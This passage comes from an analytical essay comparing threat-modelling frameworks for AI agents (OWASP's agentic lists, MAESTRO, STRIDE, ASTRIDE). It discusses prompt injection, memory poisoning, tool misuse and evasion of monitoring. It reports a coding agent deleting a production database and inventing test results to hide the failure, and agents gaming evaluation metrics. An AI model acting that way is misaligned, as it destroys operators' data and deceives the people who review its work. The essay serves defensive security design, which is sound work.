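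Here the error grew within the context of a single session. OWASP's description of T5 allows for this, because it says hallucinations in a single agent can compound through reflection, self-critique or memory recall, and only memory recall needs a store. None of the remaining threats fits the invoice error well. Tool misuse involves an attacker, and OWASP distinguishes the misaligned behaviour in T7 from hallucination. The closest match is a scenario under supply chain attacks, where few teams would look for a misread invoice. In that scenario, a coding agent from the software company Replit hallucinates a fake database, deletes the real one and invents test results to hide the failure.

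A defender of the decision path could reply that the team should have answered "yes", because OWASP's definition of memory includes the steps an agent took earlier in the current run. The invoice agent still has memory by that definition, so T5 would stay on the list. But almost every agent that works in several rounds would then have memory too, and the question would exclude few of them. The question's wording is also "stored" memory, which many developers would take to mean a database. Two careful teams could therefore select different threats for the same agent, depending on how they interpret "stored" memory.

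Taken literally, the authentication question leads a team whose agent does not verify identities to answer "no" and drop the threat of impersonation, even though impersonation is easiest when nobody checks. Similarly, a workflow with a fixed sequence of steps does not plan independently, so its team would drop T8, the threat of missing records, even though poor logging would make a workflow hard to investigate too. The tools question causes less trouble in practice, because software without tools would hardly count as an agent.

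A team can avoid most of these losses by reading each threat's full description before striking it out, and by writing down the reason. This would resemble full recording in HAZOP, and with 17 entries it would not take long. OWASP's worked examples do not record a reason for every threat they leave out. They list eleven threats for an office assistant, ten for a home security system and nine for an expense-claims agent. The lists for the office assistant and the expense-claims agent include memory poisoning but not cascading hallucination (T5), although a "yes" to the memory question should select both. OWASP does not explain the omission, so a reader cannot tell whether the contributors considered T5 and rejected it.

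### What OWASP leaves to other lists

OWASP says its 17 threats include only those that are new with agents built on large language models or take a different form in them. The list excludes general threats to web applications, programming interfaces and machine learning models because other guides cover them. OWASP names several of these guides, including its own Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It says it is "imperative" that teams identify the excluded threats and address them in their own threat models.

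So even a team that considers all 17 entries has not finished by OWASP's standards. The invoice agent's payment tool could have an ordinary flaw that lets anyone on the network call it, and nothing in T1 to T17 is meant to find that. OWASP also leaves out most of the security problems of retrieval, in which an agent searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the context. It acknowledges the risk of poisoned documents but refers readers to the LLM list. OWASP is not entirely consistent about what it leaves to that list. In a passage that remains in version 1.1, it says it has introduced no new supply chain threat because the LLM list covers the subject, but T17 is such a threat.

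The cross-references in version 1.1 cite the 2025 edition of the LLM list, whose numbering has since changed. Number 8 in that edition was weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many retrieval systems use to search text. In the 2026 order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, those weaknesses are number 9, and number 8 is hidden context exposure. Supply chain risks have moved from third to fourth.

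The LLM list could in principle catch the invoice error that the memory gate removed, because it has an entry for misinformation. The 2026 edition describes how false outputs can drive tool calls and authorise actions, leading to financial loss. But Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads say the risk moves to the agentic Top 10 once a model becomes an actor with tools and memory. A team that therefore used only the agentic list would lose the misinformation entry. Using both lists is safer, despite some duplication.

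### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, alongside version 1.1 of the longer list. OWASP (2025) calls the Top 10 a "clear starting point" and says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it. A review board included people from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. In the slide presentation *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes the aim as combining real incidents and exploits with expert views, and lists banks, government agencies and Airbus among those consulted. The launch post gives an incident for most of the ten entries, but no formula for weighing incidents against opinion.

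Sotiropoulos says that OWASP also set out to map the Top 10 to the longer list. The right-hand column below comes from comparing the short definitions in his slides with the descriptions of T1 to T17, so it shows only the closest matches and is not OWASP's own mapping.

| Entry | What happens | Closest threats |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes the agent's goals | T6 |
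| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Inherited or leaked credentials give the agent too much authority | T3, T9, part of T14 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads poisoned or fake tools, prompts or models | T17, part of T16 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code | T11 |
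| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context affects later behaviour | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads across linked agents | T5 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | T15, part of T10 |
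| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | T13, T7 |

Several entries merge threats that the longer list separates. None of the ten short definitions mentions exhausted resources or missing logs, so T4 and T8 can appear only as parts of other entries. ASI08 also matches T5 only loosely, because it concerns faults that spread between linked agents and so would not cover the invoice agent that misled itself within one session.

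The two lists classify the same incidents differently. In the longer list, the Amazon Q case and the Replit deletion are both examples of supply chain compromise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as one of a rogue agent. Either label is defensible for Amazon Q, since the attack entered through the supply chain and would have done its damage through a tool. Supply chain compromise fits the Replit case poorly, because OWASP attributes the deletion to weak separation between test and production systems and mentions no corrupted component.

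Later OWASP publications have added guidance without replacing the ten entries. In September, OWASP (2026) announced the new LLM list and Agent Control Standard. It published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide to designing and protecting agents, in November 2026, when its website still listed the December 2025 edition of the agentic Top 10.

### Ranking by incidents and indexing by component

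With the longer list, T1 to T17, a team starts from what its agent contains and looks up what could go wrong there, so it can assess a design that nobody has attacked or even built yet. The Top 10 helps a team decide what to fix first, because it starts from the problems that experts consider most serious, many of which have already caused harm.

OWASP's 2026 LLM list based 75% of its ranking on practitioners' votes and 25% on data from 6,639 incidents, according to Help Net Security. Misinformation rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters had put it near the bottom. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases.

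That explanation is plausible, but the count could be low either because attacks are rare or because victims do not report them. The way databases classify incidents may also lower the count. OWASP's June 2026 report on the state of agentic security, covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories. An incident that begins with an injected email and ends with stolen data could count as prompt injection in one database and as data disclosure in another. If databases tend to record the outcome, they can undercount a common cause such as prompt injection.

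Incident counts also depend on which agents people use. Of the 53 agentic projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, and Help Net Security reports that the coding agents account for most of the new attack data. A ranking based on this data would suit a company that runs a coding agent. The developers of the invoice agent would have less reason to trust it, since their agent writes no code and its most valuable target to an attacker is a payment tool.

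## MAESTRO's layers, from seven to ten

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) provides an architecture, a list of threats and a method, whereas OWASP provides the first two and leaves readers to choose a method. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, where Huang co-chairs working groups on AI safety. A team using MAESTRO starts by sorting its system into seven predefined layers.

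### The gaps Huang sees in older methods

Huang compares six established methods and finds that each needs substantial additions before it suits agents. He names three of them as the basis for MAESTRO. The first is STRIDE, which he considers a good starting point for familiar problems such as data tampering. However, he finds it too narrow to cover attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), and says it does not explicitly consider interactions between agents.

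PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, takes a team through seven stages, from defining objectives to analysing risk and impact. Huang values its attention to the attacker's motives but finds it laborious. He also says it needs extending to cover risks such as model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times. LINDDUN covers privacy threats, such as someone linking two records to the same person. Huang criticises it for neglecting other security threats and only partly considering how an agent's independent decisions affect privacy.

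Many of these gaps are missing examples rather than missing categories. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, so an analyst could find it with STRIDE if the system diagram included the training data. Huang's criticism is still partly fair, because a newcomer would not think to add the training data to the diagram from the word "tampering" alone.

Huang's objection about autonomy is stronger. If an agent chooses a harmful plan by itself, the failure is hard to classify as tampering, spoofing or any other act of an attacker. But his example is a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses, and corruption suggests that someone interfered with it.

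### Seven layers and 55 threats

In one of PASTA's stages, the team decomposes its own application. Huang instead supplies the decomposition, taken from his reference architecture for agents.

| Layer | Contents | Listed threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core model, such as a large language model | 6 | Inputs crafted to fool the model; hidden backdoors |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores, retrieval pipelines | 6 | Data poisoning; theft of stored data |
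| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | Malicious code in a library; badly checked inputs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud services or the company's own servers | 6 | Infected container images; hijacked computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, monitoring, logs | 6 | Rigged benchmarks; false monitoring data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all other layers | 7 | Evasion or takeover of AI security agents |
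| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet applications and users | 13 | Tool misuse; goal manipulation; fake reviews of agents |

Huang's procedure has six steps:

1. Break the system down into components according to the seven layers, and define the agents' capabilities, goals and interactions.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that arise from interactions between layers.
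4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan how to reduce the most important ones.
6. Put the measures in place, watch for new threats and update the model.

The seven layers contain 50 threats. For the third step, Huang adds five that cross layers: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one layer to reach others), privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from one agent to the next. Some of the 55 entries repeat the same threat. Denial of service appears in four layers and model theft in three, while supply chain attacks and lateral movement each appear once within a layer and again in the cross-layer list.

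Some of this repetition is useful, since protecting a database from overload takes different measures from protecting a logging system. But it makes the total a poor guide to coverage.

The spread of threats across layers is also odd, because five layers have exactly six each. That would be unlikely if Huang had derived the threats from each layer's contents, so the evenness was probably an editorial choice.

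Five of layer 7's 13 threats concern markets for agents, such as manipulated prices and a registry with false listings. The invoice agent is not on any market, so its developers could reasonably ignore these five. But the layer also contains tool misuse and goal manipulation, which could affect almost any agent and correspond to the first two entries in OWASP's Top 10. A team that skipped layer 7 because Huang describes it as a "marketplace" would miss both.

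Huang may have kept these two threats away from the model because of a view he set out in a 2026 post for the Cloud Security Alliance, after agents had attacked other companies during evaluations. He argued that models can only generate tokens (pieces of text), while the application built on top of the model can carry out an attack. On that view, though, tool misuse would fit better in layer 3, with the software that executes tool calls.

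Layer 6's threat list is narrower than its title suggests. Huang describes the layer as covering security and compliance controls for every agent, but he also assumes that companies use AI agents as security tools, and all seven threats concern those security agents. The list doesn't cover a flaw in the invoice agent's rule about payments above 1,000 euros, because that rule is ordinary code.

Huang doesn't list prompt injection under any layer. He mentions it later in the article, where he describes eight common agent designs and gives one example threat for most of them. He assigns prompt injection to conversational agents with few constraints, although an agent that reads suppliers' emails faces it too. Human oversight also comes up only among these designs. There, the threat is that an attacker manipulates human feedback to change the agent's behaviour, so the list has no counterpart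 to OWASP's T10, in which an attacker wears down the approver with requests. All six threats in layer 1 involve an attacker, so they leave out models that misbehave on their own.

The number of threats in a layer therefore reflects what the author had in mind more than how dangerous the layer is. A later application of MAESTRO, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025), has a quite different spread. It places the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol mainly in layer 3, where it lists four threats, compared with two each in layers 1 and 2 and one in layer 4.

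### How a layer differs from a HAZOP node

A HAZOP node is one section of a particular design, whereas a MAESTRO layer groups all technology of one type, wherever it occurs in the system. Layer 4, for example, is the infrastructure on which the agents run. That description does not include how the infrastructure should behave, so a team cannot get a meaningful deviation by combining it with MORE or LATE. The team has to take the threats from Huang's list or its own knowledge.

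The number of prompts in a HAZOP grows with the design because each new node brings its own parameters, whereas MAESTRO has the same 55 entries for the invoice agent as for a bank with 200 agents. A team could repeat the list for every component in a layer, but Huang asks only that it tailor the threats to the system. agentic-threat-modeling's *Overview*, part of a community guide to MAESTRO, states that the attack surface of a multi-agent system grows combinatorially with its number of components. If so, a fixed list covers a smaller share of the attack surface as the system grows.

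Layers do not match interfaces either. When the invoice agent calls its payment tool, the model writes the request (layer 1), the framework reads and executes it (layer 3), servers carry it (layer 4) and logs record it (layer 5). The approval rule, which belongs in layer 6, may hold it back. Tool misuse, the threat that fits best, is in layer 7. A team working layer by layer would examine this one call several times but might not ask what a correct call looks like.

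Huang and Habler found the same thing with Agent2Agent, which involves all seven layers. They place the protocol mainly in layer 3 but say it also interacts directly with layers 1, 2, 5 and 6. They add that layer 4 is always relevant and that layer 7 becomes critical once several agents interact.

Their threat list includes malicious content in a message between agents three times, as an evasion attack on the model in layer 1, as data poisoning in layer 2, and as message injection in layer 3. All three entries list input checking as a defence, and each adds one of its own: checking the model's output in layer 1, tracking where data came from in layer 2, and signing messages digitally in layer 3. The repetition can help a team notice the problem, as HAZOP's overlapping guidewords do, but it also means that one malicious message is recorded as three threats.

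Layers can still be a sensible way to divide work. The people who run a company's servers are rarely the people who choose its language model, so each group can take the layer it knows. This is close to Shostack's argument that teams deal best with threats to their own part of a system.

People who apply MAESTRO often add a second decomposition that does follow the data. Before identifying threats, a team using agentic-threat-modeling's ten-phase *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* maps components to layers, but also documents data flows, finds where data passes between zones of trust, and tracks valuable assets through the system.

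A software tool called TITO works in a similar way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes how TITO originally read a program's code, identified assets and data flows, and classified the threats with a variant of STRIDE. It could flag a risky database query but did not trace the query's contents back to a language model's tool call, and before that to a user's unchecked input. Its developers then added MAESTRO's layers as a further classification, which by their own assessment changed what the tool could detect. In both cases the layers label parts that someone has already found by other means, a more modest role than Huang's first step gives them.

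### OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (OWASP, April 2025) applies OWASP's threat list to multi-agent systems and uses MAESTRO's layers to organise the analysis. According to hackernoobtips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, a blog summary of the guide, OWASP also examines how four features of agents make threats worse: unpredictable output, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents.

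OWASP adjusted some of the layers. According to the summary, layer 5 includes the interfaces through which humans oversee agents, so it now covers the invoice agent's approver. Layer 1 includes alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. Layer 7 covers interactions among agents, people and external tools, a more accurate description than "marketplace".

The guide has three case studies: an agent that handles expense claims, a framework for agents that trade on blockchains, and the Model Context Protocol. agentic-threat-modeling's *Case Studies* presents them as plausible scenarios rather than records of real incidents. Several need no attacker:

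- The expense agent approves a receipt the first time and flags the identical receipt the second time, because the model's output varies.
- The company changes its expense policy but does not update the database that the agent searches, so the agent applies the old rules.
- A blockchain agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps submitting transactions, each of which costs money.
- Several trading agents react to the same market signals and together crash the price of a token.

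These are hazards in the safety engineer's sense. A HAZOP team could have found the second by applying the guideword LATE and asking what happens if a policy update reaches the database too late. OWASP's contributors found it by working through a concrete system, which suggests that the worked example helped at least as much as the layers.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared the guide with research on multi-agent security. They proposed 17 further classes of threat, of which they judged ten to be missing from the guide and seven to be only partly covered. One is metric overfitting, in which agents learn to satisfy a test without doing the task, for instance by including the keywords that an evaluation script checks for. Huang's layer 5 already had an entry on manipulated metrics, but in that entry an outside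 adversary manipulates them.

In another class, a defence causes the failure. A security filter drops a detail when it rewrites a user's question to a database, and the database then returns the wrong data or data the user should not see.

The 17 classes are not fully separate, since Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say that a hallucination passed between agents can trigger two of the others. They describe their accompanying test strategies as intended "to ensure complete coverage", but their method does not support this claim. They drew the classes from current research and give no argument that the list is complete.

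### Two different threats called T16

A community project called agentic-threat-modeling has turned OWASP's guide into a playbook with checklists and templates. A team can also open the playbook in the coding tool Claude Code and have a language model run the analysis. The team describes the business, components and data flows, the model identifies threats, and the team reviews the results.

agentic-threat-modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* begins with OWASP's original 15 threats and continues the numbering from T16 to T47. It reserves T26 and T27 for future use, so the extension adds 30 threats. The extension and version 1.1 of OWASP's own list use the same two numbers for different things:

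| Number | OWASP version 1.1 | Community playbook |
|---|---|---|
| T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Model Inconsistency: the same input gets different results |
| T17 | Supply Chain Compromise | Semantic Drift: the agent searches outdated material |

The clash arose because the playbook builds on the first version of OWASP's list. A notice from agentic-threat-modeling dated February 2026 still listed that version as current, two months after OWASP published version 1.1. The project warns that its extra numbers are its own and asks anyone who cites them to say so. Otherwise, "T17: addressed" in a security report could mean either that the developers vetted their software suppliers or that they refreshed a database. Huang and Habler use yet another scheme, in which T1.1 is the first threat in layer 1 and is unrelated to OWASP's T1.

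After these 45 threats, the playbook adds 12 "blindspot vectors", which the project says neither OWASP's 15 threats nor its own extension covers adequately. In one, a tool's provider changes the tool's description after a company has approved it, so the agent starts using the tool differently. In another, an agent's permission expires between the moment the software checks it and the moment the agent acts. In a third, an attacker floods the logs with innocent-looking entries until nobody notices the important ones.

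The project assigns each blindspot to the layers it affects, and 11 of the 12 affect more than one. Seven involve layer 3, more than any other layer. Only four involve layer 7, which had by far the most threats in Huang's list, even though both lists use the same seven layers.

The playbook also has a grid that looks much like a HAZOP worksheet. Its rows are OWASP's 15 original threats, and its columns are the seven layers plus one for cross-layer effects. agentic-threat-modeling marks 36 of the 120 cells as relevant and tells users to check every cell. It calls the grid the main tool for "ensuring comprehensive coverage".

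The grid resembles HAZOP only to a limited extent, because its rows are threats that someone has already named, whereas HAZOP's guidewords can lead a team to a deviation nobody had listed. A team that checks all 120 cells will know where each of the 15 threats might occur, but the grid won't prompt them to look for others. The project partly acknowledges this by sending users to separate checklists for its additional threats.

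### Version 2

On 22 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance released a second version of MAESTRO, with ten layers. *MAESTRO v2* (2026) was still labelled "Open Peer Review" in September, so the layers could change in response to reviewers' comments.

The new layers follow a reference architecture that the Alliance published on the same day. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) divides this architecture into three domains. The Alliance's summaries do not list the ten layers individually or show which of the old ones moved, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the names.

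| Domain | New layers | Likely counterparts among the old seven |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge | 1–3 | Foundation models; data operations; deployment and infrastructure |
| Agency, Environment, and Execution | 4–7 | Agent frameworks; agent ecosystem |
| Governance and Accountability | 8–10 | Evaluation and observability; security and compliance |

If this matching is right, the first domain still has three layers, the second has grown from two to four, and the third from two to three. Most of the growth would then be in the part of the system where agents act, which would make sense because the old layer 7 contained so many unrelated threats. The Alliance describes the redesign as an alignment with the reference architecture and does not mention this reason. It also stresses that compromised agents act as "embedded insider threats operating at machine speed"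 with legitimate credentials.

That concern about insiders may explain why cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management are prominent. Together they enforce what the Alliance calls a Trust Control Plane, a central set of controls over what agents may do. It is unclear from the summary whether the cross-cutting layers are the three governance layers or are additional to the ten. Either would be consistent with the first version, in which the security layer was numbered but also cut across the others.

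The reference architecture also includes threat models for different types of agent and aligns its controls with OWASP's Top 10. Separate models for each type could reduce the number of entries that do not apply, such as marketplace threats for an agent that is not on a marketplace.

The new layers most immediately affect the records of teams that have already used MAESTRO. A finding filed under layer 4 in 2025 concerned servers and cloud services, but layer 4 now belongs to the domain of agency, environment and execution. Teams therefore need to note the MAESTRO version beside each old finding before comparing it with a new one.

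## STRIDE applied to agents

Unlike MAESTRO, which defines both the layers and the threats in advance, STRIDE supplies only six categories of threat. The team diagrams its own system and applies the categories to each part. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed the approach at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox.

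### The diagram and the six words

STRIDE normally starts from a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a guide by four Microsoft engineers, use four kinds of element:

- External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, such as a supplier.
- Processes are running programs.
- Data stores hold data at rest, such as files and databases.
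- Data flows are the arrows that carry data between the other elements.

They add trust boundaries, dotted lines between trusted and untrusted elements, and admit that these are perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* defines a trust boundary more precisely, as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels.

Hernan and colleagues model a system that collects sales figures from laptops and analyses them on a server. Their first diagram shows nobody reading the database, because the customer never mentioned readers. They correct this because who reads the data matters for security. They also redraw the laptops as external entities, since an attacker can send the server anything and its designers should not assume that the official software is sending the data.

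Each of the six STRIDE categories is the opposite of a property a secure system should have. The examples below come from *STRIDE Chart* (Shostack, 2007). Shostack found that Microsoft's developers brainstormed much better with this structure than without it.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing a packet as it crosses a network |
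| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Falsely claiming "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user becomes an administrator |

In the variant called STRIDE-per-element, a second table shows which threats to consider for each kind of element:

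| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | For logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Logs are an exception because someone who deletes the record of an action can then deny it. A diagram with P processes, S data stores, F data flows and E external entities therefore yields

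6P + 3S + 3F + 2E

prompts, plus one for each store that holds logs. A business application with 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities would have 166. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for even a tiny diagram but says that many or most of them are not meaningful. If any program may call a component, for instance, it makes no difference whether the caller has disguised its identity.

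### How close STRIDE comes to guidewords

Of the agent frameworks, STRIDE is the most like HAZOP, because it also applies a fixed vocabulary to the parts of a design. A team can sensibly ask how "tampering" might affect a new kind of data store, even if nobody has ever attacked one. By contrast, the OWASP and MAESTRO lists mostly contain attacks that someone has already described.

The blank cells in the table have a weaker basis than the pairs that a HAZOP team strikes out as meaningless. Shostack says the method came from an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, which showed that certain threats cluster around certain elements. The table reflects the problems for which Microsoft issues software updates, and he makes "no claim of universal applicability". He suggests that one blank cell, information disclosure by an external entity, would describe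 some privacy problems. That cell could matter for an agent whose model runs on an outside provider's servers.

STRIDE's coverage also depends on its six properties. By definition, a breach of any one falls under a category, but some harms breach none. Bishop Fox describes an AI travel agent that has to buy the cheapest flight. An airline lowers its ticket price and raises its fees, so the agent picks a trip that costs more overall. The airline has not disguised its identity or altered anyone else's data, and the agent is authorised to buy tickets.

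Hernan and colleagues define integrity broadly, as requiring that data change only in "appropriate ways", so this could count as a failure of integrity. But the matching threat in STRIDE is tampering, and a team that looks for tampering will probably look for an intruder.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) states that once a team knows the elements, STRIDE "automatically" determines the list of potential threats. Hernan and colleagues, also at Microsoft, claim more modestly that a team that deals with every threat to every component can argue that its system is secure but can't prove it, because threats frequently appear only when systems are joined together.

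Their own example also shows that the six words can miss a simple attack. After applying them to the sales system, they consulted a set of threat trees, which break down a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, into specific ways to carry it out. The first question about tampering led them to see that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. Four specialists had already considered tampering on that arrow and missed this. Threat trees add knowledge of particular attacks, much as an experienced engineer does in a HAZOP. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides a later set that builds on the earlier ones.

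### One model in four roles

To use the per-element table, the team has to know what kind of element each one is. Bishop Fox argues that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The invoice agent runs as a process, holds suppliers' details in its context, carries text from emails into payment requests, and decides, much as an employee would, whom to pay.

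In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi chose to draw a medical assistant's language model as a process because it handles queries and generates strategies. In the version of the STRIDE table they used, a data store faces tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service, and a process also faces spoofing and elevation of privilege. Two analysts who agree about how a system works can therefore identify different threats if they choose different symbols for the model.

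Drawing the model as a process keeps all six STRIDE categories, but the team then mostly asks what other people could do to the model. Drawing it as an external entity forces the team to ask what the model might do to everything else.

A model that misreads an email can cause harm even if nobody has broken into it, so the analysis should also treat the model as a possible source of threats. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. The developers of an invoice agent could do the same by placing the model outside the trust boundary and checking each payment request as if a stranger had sent it. They would still need to examine the model as a possible victim.

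STRIDE works well on its own for some agents. Bishop Fox also considers a simpler travel assistant that only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. It makes no autonomous decisions and contacts no outside services, so replacing it with ordinary software would not materially change the threats.

### Trust boundaries that depend on what the model reads

The invoice agent's scaffold joins emails, memory notes and tool results into one context. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls this prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary", because assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. A conventional diagram might show the whole scaffold as one process owned by one company.

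Shostack's definition of a trust boundary doesn't quite fit an agent that reads a hostile email. The agent has the same permission to make payments before and after reading it, but afterwards the sender may influence how the agent uses that permission. A diagram based on privilege levels would not show this change. The team could draw a permanent boundary around the model, but whether a stranger is influencing the model would still depend on what it has read in that session.

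Shostack described a related problem in 2008. Data that has passed a check is trusted only for certain purposes, and he wanted languages that could express those purposes and tools that could use them. The invoice agent may reasonably treat an email as evidence of what a supplier *claims* to be owed, but it should not treat it as authority to change the supplier's bank account.

Where a team draws a trust boundary matters a great deal if it ignores everything inside. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which builds on Nagaraja and Bahsi's study, defines eight trust boundaries, treats flows that cross them as possible attack routes, and assumes that flows within them are secure. If a memory store and a model were inside the same boundary, the analysis would consider the risk of a poisoned note entering the store from outside, but not the risk of the model reading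 it later.

Hernan and colleagues were more cautious. They would spend less effort on flows inside a boundary but still examine them, because anything can fail and a designer may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

STRIDE can be productive for agents when the boundaries are placed carefully. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applies it to the source code of OpenClaw, an agent runtime (the software that runs an agent). The analysis finds three main places where outside material gains privileges inside the runtime. For each, it examines the data an attacker could control, the privileged operation that follows, and the code that handles the change in privilege.

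This produces four of STRIDE's six categories, but tampering appears in two forms: untrusted text entering the prompt, and untrusted data steering the agent's use of tools and skills. STRIDE's original categories therefore covered two of the best-known problems with agents once the diagram showed where they could occur.

### A trial on a working system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three AI-specific methods on a small company's software, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. This is the system with the 166 prompts calculated above. The paper focuses on the four processes that use language models and compares the results with OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications.

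Of the three methods, the AI-as-a-Service framework combines STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning, and ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that adds AI components to the diagram and draws on outside threat databases. Nine of OWASP's ten categories were relevant to the system.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service (STRIDE-based) | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
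|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain; output handling; excessive agency; system prompt leakage; misinformation | No | No | No |

The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, even though the system reads emails from outsiders. It did identify evasion, in which an attacker manipulates inputs to alter the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing, and another researcher might have counted that as prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left a category blank when the match was unclear, and they acknowledge that their interpretation may have influenced the results.

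The absence of "excessive agency", which covers agents with more power or independence than they need, is harder to explain as a difference in labels. STRIDE's closest category is elevation of privilege, but that means gaining capabilities without authorisation, and a company that gives its agent too much access has authorised that access.

The trial covered only one system and measured agreement with another published list, so it cannot show how many real threats each method missed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Scandariato and others, who found ordinary STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to overlooking threats. That makes the gaps in the trial less surprising, although the methods tested included additions for AI.

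### ASTRIDE's extra letter

Several projects have responded to such gaps by adding categories. A team can test whether a new category works as a guideword by applying it to a part of the design that nobody has yet attacked. A guideword should still lead the team to a sensible question there. If the team can use the category only by recalling attacks it already knows, the category only groups those attacks.

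Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add the letter A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". It covers prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation. They also automate the analysis, in three stages:

1. A user submits a picture of the system's architecture.
2. Three vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text, separately list threats, the components they affect and possible defences.
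3. Software agents combine the three lists into a prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which reconciles them into one threat model.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 diagrams, setting aside about 200 for testing and training the vision-language models on the rest. A program generated the diagrams and labelled their threats.

ASTRIDE's evaluation is too limited to support the claim that it "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". The paper reports no precision (the share of its findings that are correct), no recall (the share of real threats that it finds), and no comparison with human analysts or ordinary STRIDE. Instead, it shows how one model's errors fell during training. The model kept making more errors on unfamiliar examples than on training examples, which the paper acknowledges as a sign of overfitting. This means that the model learned details of its training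 set that may not carry over to new diagrams.

The paper also compares two models before and after training. One initially reported only prompt injection in an example system, then added context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation after training. This shows that the model learned to report more of the categories in its training data, but not that the new findings were correct or that it would notice a threat the data never named.

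The final stage also offers little protection against omissions. The published prompt gives gpt-oss the three lists but not the diagram, so gpt-oss has no direct way to discover a component that all three models overlooked.

The letter A, for "agent-specific attack", is mostly a label for four familiar attacks. Under "tampering", a team considers whether someone could change something in the system, but under A it considers only whether one of the four attacks could happen there. The category isn't defined by a property that the attacks violate. At least two of the four also fit under tampering, as the OpenClaw analysis showed. The letter can still usefully remind a team that knows little about agents to consider prompt injection, but a short checklist would do the same.

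### STRIDE GPT and the record of skipped parts

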